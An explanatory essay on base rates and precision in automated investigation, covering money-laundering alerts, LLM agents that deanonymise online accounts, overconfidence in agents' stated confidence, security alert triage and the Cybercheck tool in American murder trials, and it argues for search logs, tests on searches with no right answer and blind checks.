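Some matched pairs of voter registrations belong to two different people. Others belong to one person who moved, never cancelled the old registration and votes only once. Better matching would protect the first group but not the second, because being registered twice is poor evidence of voting twice. Officials could avoid most of the harm by writing to voters before deleting any registrations.

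### Money-laundering alerts

Banks use software to flag transactions that might be money laundering. Staff review the alerts and report the suspicious ones to the authorities. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 banks in 2018 and found that they had reviewed about 16 million alerts in the previous year and filed about 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the median bank that kept track, 4% of reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. If that share applied to all the reports, about one alert in 600 would have led to follow-up.

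These figures are old, and they come from a group that wanted lighter rules. They also don't measure precision, because a report with no follow-up may still have helped investigators, who can search stored reports without telling the bank. Banks seldom learn whether a customer was laundering money. If they train a model on their staff's decisions to file reports, it predicts what staff find suspicious.

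Machine learning can still reduce the workload. HSBC reported in 2023 that a system it had developed with Google raised 60% fewer alerts and found two to four times as much suspicious activity. If 4 in 100 alerts had been worth reporting before, 8 to 16 in 40 would be with the new system, a precision of 20% to 40%. The newest products are AI agents that gather the records behind an alert and recommend whether to close it. Closing alerts faster saves money, but it improves detection only if the agents close the right ones. To check, a bank could have investigators re-examine a random sample of closed alerts, along with some accounts that never raised one, without telling them what the software had concluded.

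## AI agents that search and investigate on their own

In most of the searches described so far, people did the work around the software, such as choosing the image and the database and looking for corroboration. Working on its own, an AI agent can read the evidence, decide what to search for, run the searches, pick a candidate, collect supporting facts and write up the case. Police suppliers have started to sell such tools. Forensic Focus' *Agentic AI For Digital Investigations* (2026) presents Genesis, a product from the phone-forensics company Cellebrite that lets investigators ask questions about their evidence. Cellebrite's representative says that examiners stay in control.

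### What a finished case leaves out

Suppose a company asks an agent to find out who runs an anonymous account that has threatened its staff. The posts contain 40 personal details, such as a home town, a hobby and a former job, and a random person who isn't the author has a 10% chance of sharing each one. The agent searches the profiles of a million people, and the author is not among them.

Suppose an AI agent searches a million people for an unknown author by checking 40 independent details, and a wrong person has a one-in-ten chance of sharing each one. A typical wrong person shares four details, but about three or four people in the million will share at least 15 by luck. The agent picks one of them and lists the 15 matches. If someone had named those 15 details beforehand, the chance of a given stranger sharing them all would have been one in a quadrillion. That figure doesn't apply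 here because the agent chose both the man and the details after looking. The real author would probably have matched on far more than 15 of the 40, but a reviewer can't see that this match falls short if the case file leaves out the other 25.

The number of comparisons is also unknown. An agent makes hidden comparisons each time it rewords a query or switches from one candidate to another, much like the examiner who slides a wire along a blade. If it uses a web search engine, nobody knows how many people the search covered.

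The supporting facts an agent finds can have the same weakness as a line-up after a face search, because they may only reflect the traits the search selected for. If the agent picked a man because his profile mentions Denver and beekeeping, his name in the newsletter of a Denver beekeeping club adds almost no evidence that he is the right man.

### A test on anonymous accounts

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models, the technology behind chatbots, can identify the people behind online accounts. For ethical reasons, they mostly avoided truly anonymous accounts and used people who had already revealed who they were, for example by linking to their LinkedIn page. A language model removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a description of each person, and an agent with web access then tried to identify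 the person. The researchers could check its answers against the links they had removed.

The agent could also decline to name anyone. Recall is the share of all targets that it identified correctly.

| Targets | Number | Right | Wrong | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users of Hacker News, a technology forum | 338 | 226 | 25 | 67% | 90% |
| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 | 5 | 52% | 72% |
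| Reddit users asking for career advice | 36 | 9 | 1 | 25% | 90% |

The last two rows come from small samples. Nine right answers in a sample of ten are compatible with a true precision of about 60% to 98%.

Lermen and colleagues also tried the agent on real interviews that Anthropic, an AI company, had published after removing some personal details. The agent named 11 of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. They judged nine of the names to be right, but nobody could confirm this because there was no list of true identities.

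They also built a fixed pipeline for larger pools. Software narrows down the candidates, and language models then compare the closest ones and score the best match. Raising the score needed for a hit increases precision and lowers recall. The researchers compared the pipeline with an adapted version of a 2008 method that had linked anonymous film ratings to named accounts. The table shows the recall of each at 99% precision.

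| Task | Candidates | Older method | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a LinkedIn page to a Hacker News account | 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| Match a Reddit user's earlier comments to later ones | 10,000 | 0.2% | 38.4% |
| Match a Reddit user's comments in different film forums | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |

In the second and third tasks, the researchers split one person's comments into two artificial accounts, so they knew the right answer. The film task was hard because the pipeline received only opinions about films, and nearly half of the users had discussed just one film in both accounts. When the researchers lowered the required precision to 90%, recall was 3.1% for those users and 48.1% for users who had discussed at least ten films in both. Having the model reason for longer raised overall recall only from 5.2% to 8.5%, so the amount of shared material mattered much more.

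All of these results probably overstate how well the software works. People who link their accounts to their real names are less careful than people who want to hide, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than two separate accounts belonging to the same person. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

Recall fell slowly as the pool of candidates grew. In the LinkedIn task, at 90% precision, the pipeline found 68% of targets among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. Recall for a simpler version that used only similarity fell from 48% to 27%. The researchers extrapolated the trend in a straight line and estimated a recall of about 45% among a million candidates and 27% among 100 million. The second estimate assumes that the trend holds in a pool more than 1,000 times as large as any they tested.

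### Why precision does not transfer

In each of the agent tests and the pipeline results above, there was a correct match to find. An investigator working from a real anonymous account doesn't know whether one exists, because the owner may have left no other trace online.

Suppose a system finds 90% of the targets who are present and never confuses them with anyone else, but names somebody in 10% of the searches where the target is absent. In 1,000 searches with half the targets present, it names 450 people correctly and 50 wrongly, a precision of 90%. If only one target in twenty is present, the same system names 45 correctly and 95 wrongly, and its precision falls to 32%.

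Some errors don't depend on absent targets. A system can also name the wrong person when the right one is available. Let s be the share of searches in which the target is present, r the recall, w the share of present targets for whom the system names someone else, and f the share of absent targets for whom it names anyone. Lermen and colleagues derive:

precision = s × r / (s × r + s × w + (1−s) × f)

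If f were zero, precision would be the same no matter how many targets were missing. For the Hacker News agent, r is 67% and w is 7.4%, but f is unknown because no target was missing. The next table shows what the agent's 90% precision would become at three invented values of f.

| Absent targets for whom it names someone | All present | Half present | One in twenty present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 89% | 72% |
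| 10% | 90% | 79% | 25% |
| 30% | 90% | 64% | 10% |

The agent declined to answer in about a quarter of the Hacker News cases, which is a good sign but doesn't settle which row applies. The right-hand column is more relevant because each search cost only $1 to $4, so people can afford to run the agent on thousands of accounts whose owners it has little chance of finding.

Lermen and colleagues tested a version of their pipeline by adding 5,000 Reddit users who had no second account in the pool and measuring how often the software named someone anyway. From these rates, they calculated that even if only one user in 10,000 had a second account in the pool, the software could still find at least 9% of those users at 90% precision.

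The data don't support a conclusion that strong. To keep 90% precision when matches are so rare, the pipeline could name someone for only about one absent user in a million. A single false hit among the 5,000 would have lowered the calculated precision to about 4%, so the researchers must have used a threshold that none of them passed. But zero errors in 5,000 searches are compatible with a true error rate of up to 0.06%, and at that rate precision would be about 1.5%. The result is still impressive, but it supports 90% precision at this threshold only if at least about 6% of the users are findable, which is far more than one in 10,000.

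### How far to trust an agent's stated confidence

Agents often give a confidence level with their answers, and studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly find that these levels are too high. *BrowseConf* (2025) tested agents on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Even the best model was right only 53% of the time when it gave a confidence of 90% to 94%.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) had agents estimate whether attempts at 100 difficult programming tasks had succeeded. The GPT model's average estimate was 73%, while the true success rate was 35%. For Gemini, the figures were 77% and 22%, and for Claude, 61% and 27%.

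Newer models are better, but they can still be overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) covered models from six companies and found that they stated confidence above 80 for 72% of their wrong answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98 on average and was right about 82% of the time. Its stated confidence implies odds of 49 to 1, while its accuracy implies less than 5 to 1, so a reviewer who took the stated number literally would overstate the odds more than tenfold. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean material and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. A correction that suits one company's model would therefore be wrong for another's.

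*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent that has committed to an action tends to justify it instead of criticising it. This matters for investigations because an agent that has named a suspect and spent an hour collecting supporting facts has made that kind of commitment.

The numbers are still useful for sorting. In the BrowseComp tests, answers with confidence below 70% were almost never right, while those above 95% were right more than twice as often as the average. A fraud team could therefore read the most confident cases first. Before treating the number as a probability, the team would have to calibrate it, as a laboratory does with similarity scores. Developers can also improve the numbers by training the agents. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that training made search agents better calibrated without reducing their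 accuracy, and that the improvement carried over to unfamiliar questions.

An agent that is well calibrated in one setting will be overconfident in another where targets are absent more often, because calibration, like precision, depends on how often the target is present.

### Sorting security alerts

Computer security researchers ran into the base-rate problem long before anyone built AI agents. In a paper published in 2000, the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson considered a network that produces a million log records a day, of which 20 come from attacks. Even if a detector caught all 20 and raised a false alarm on only 1 ordinary record in 100,000, about 10 of its 30 daily alarms would be false. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 98% of its alarms would be false. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits the usefulness of such a system more than the detection rate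 does.

Security companies now offer agents that read the alarms first and forward the ones that look real. The detector with 1,000 false alarms and 20 true ones has a precision of 2%. If an agent dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the true ones, it forwards 10 false alarms and 19 true ones, and precision rises to 66%.

But the calculation assumes that the agent's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 false alarms come from administrators doing unusual but legitimate work at night, which the agent also mistakes for an attack. It forwards all 50, and precision is only 24%. Asking the administrators would help more than having a second agent read the same logs. As with money-laundering alerts, someone also has to re-examine a sample of the closed alarms for real attacks.

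### Cybercheck in American murder cases

American police have used an automated investigator called Cybercheck in murder cases. Made by the Canadian company Global Intelligence, it takes basic details of a case and returns a report that places a person near a scene at a particular time. To do this, it links email addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers into a "cyber profile" and identifies the wireless networks that profile contacted. Wired's *This AI Tool Helped Convict People of Murder* (2024) reports that the company's founder, Adam Mosher, testified that the process uses only public data and needs no human once an investigator has entered the details.

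In August 2020, gunmen in Akron, Ohio, killed a 20-month-old boy. Detectives suspected Phillip Mendoza, but location data from his phone company and Google did not place him at the scene. Two years later, a Cybercheck report placed him there with "93.13%" accuracy. Mendoza's lawyer then noticed that police had apparently entered the date of the shooting as 20 August instead of 2 August. Cybercheck produced a second report with the correct date that was otherwise identical, including the time of day, the networks and the accuracy figure.

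Global Intelligence stood by both reports and told Wired that it is not uncommon to find the same profile and device at a place on another date. For both reports to be right, Mendoza must have stood in the same spot, at the same time of day and for equally long, 18 days apart. The other explanation is that the result did not depend on the date. If so, Cybercheck would have reported him at the scene whether or not he was there on the night of the shooting, and the likelihood ratio is 1. According to The Week's *Questions arise over the use of an AI crime-fighting tool*, a forensics company hired to review the evidence submitted a report to the court questioning the system's accuracy because of the two Cybercheck reports.

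Mosher also testified, in November 2022, that only one of about 2,900 searches had put a person in the wrong place. This is hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures in Cybercheck's own reports, such as the 97.25% in a Texas report. If figures of 93% to 97% were typical and calibrated, 2,900 searches should have produced roughly 80 to 200 errors. It is also unclear how anyone could have counted the errors, since police usually ask for such a search because they don't know where the person was.

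Several customers described worse results. Ohio's state investigators asked an email provider about an account that Cybercheck had linked to a suspect, and the provider replied that the account had never existed. In Aurora, Colorado, Cybercheck tied a suspect to a router at a house, but the person who had lived there for more than 20 years had never owned a router by that name. In another case, the Aurora police came to favour a different suspect. The company's staff then suggested that the two men had been in the same car, although a detective thought they were enemies. Wired also found cases where the information seems to have been accurate. An Illinois detective got a new lead on a missing girl but could not use it to get a search warrant, because it came with no supporting evidence.

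The tool's most serious defect for a reviewer was that, by Mosher's account, Cybercheck does not record where its data came from or how it connected them. He said it also discards anything it classifies as irrelevant, including information that might contradict the result. He explained that keeping everything would take too much storage, and that a skilled investigator could find the same facts again. Researchers at the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, doubted that the facts could be found again. They said an analyst could learn when a device contacted a wireless network only by intercepting the signal or getting access to the device or the network's logs, none of which is public.

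Appeal courts in Ohio have dealt with the tool three times without deciding whether it works:

- In Ohio Court of Appeals' *State v. Black* (2024), jurors had heard Mosher place a murder suspect at the scene. The court upheld the conviction. It assumed, without deciding, that the testimony was improper, and found that other evidence pointed to Black.
- In Ohio Court of Appeals' *State v. Carr* (2024), a trial judge had given prosecutors 48 hours to hand over Cybercheck's software and excluded the report when they failed. The appeal judges called this too severe, since the trial judge could have postponed the trial or held a hearing on reliability, which the defence had not requested.
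- In Ohio Court of Appeals' *State v. Rankin* (2024), the trial judge had tried to reproduce the results with Google. The appeal court reversed the exclusion because judges may not do their own research.

Prosecutors often withdrew Cybercheck reports once defence lawyers challenged them, so courts seldom ruled on whether they were reliable. One exception was in New York, where state police arrested Edward Holley in 2023 for a murder committed 20 years earlier and cited Cybercheck in the criminal complaint (Gomez, 2024, *News 12 uncovers ‘questionable’ AI evidence used by state police*). The court later excluded the Cybercheck evidence as unreliable. Holley spent more than two years in jail and went through two trials before a jury acquitted him in March 2026 (Gomez, 2026, *Edward Holley speaks out after acquittal in Megan McDonald murder retrial*).

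Other suspects were convicted. Mendoza pleaded guilty in 2024, and a Texas jury convicted the man in the 97.25% report without hearing about the report. The county prosecutor's office in Akron told Wired that, in the cases that went to trial, Cybercheck had found things that detectives had also found. This is weak evidence that Cybercheck is accurate, because police had often given the tool the name of someone they already suspected. If 80% of such suspects are found guilty, a program that always places the suspect at the scene will agree with the verdict about 80% of the time.

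### Logs, empty searches and fresh checks

A reviewer can't weigh an agent's case without knowing how the agent arrived at it. The software that runs the agent should therefore save every query, the database or search engine that received it, the size of the pool searched, if known, and each candidate the agent considered and dropped, with the reason. The software has to record this automatically, because a summary the agent writes afterwards is part of the case under review. If Cybercheck had kept such a log, Mendoza's lawyer could have quickly checked whether the networks in the two reports came from two different days.

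In the example of the threatening account, a log would also record the 25 details that didn't match and the two or three other people who fitted about as well. It won't always include the number of comparisons, because search companies don't disclose how their engines choose results. Lermen and colleagues had the same difficulty and could not tell how much of their agent's success was due to the search engine. None of the studies above tested whether reviewers make better decisions with a log, so the case for logs rests on the arithmetic and on what went wrong without them.

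The second thing to ask for is the agent's results on searches with no right answer. An agency can take solved cases, remove the culprit's records from the data and run the agent again, or give it descriptions of invented people. Any name it returns is then a false hit. If it names nobody in 300 such searches, its true rate of false hits is probably below 1%, which would put it near the top row of the earlier table. Lermen and colleagues ran this test on their pipeline but not on the agent, which is the version most like a real investigator.

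The third is a check by a person or program that has not seen the agent's conclusion. For example, the checker could receive the anonymous posts and ten profiles, including those of the suspect and the closest rejected candidates, without learning which one the agent chose. A checker who reads the agent's argument first will tend to agree with it, as people did when they saw two faces labeled as a match.

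In a related test, *Agentic Uncertainty* found that a reviewing agent with an adversarial brief gave the best-calibrated estimates of whether code worked. That reviewer was given the finished work, so the result supports asking a critic to attack the case but doesn't measure what a blind check adds. The pipeline for anonymous accounts also used a second, stronger model to verify each proposed match. Together, choosing from a shortlist and verifying the choice raised recall in the LinkedIn task from 4.4% to 45.1% at 99% precision. But the second model was told which candidate the first had proposed, and both worked from the same text.

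A blind check on the same text would still have trouble with a close look-alike, especially if both checkers use the same model and tend to make the same mistakes. Login records are a better test for an anonymous account, if police can get them from the website with a court order. The agent never had access to these records, so it could not have picked a suspect because of them. They can therefore add strong evidence, as a phone's location can after a face search.
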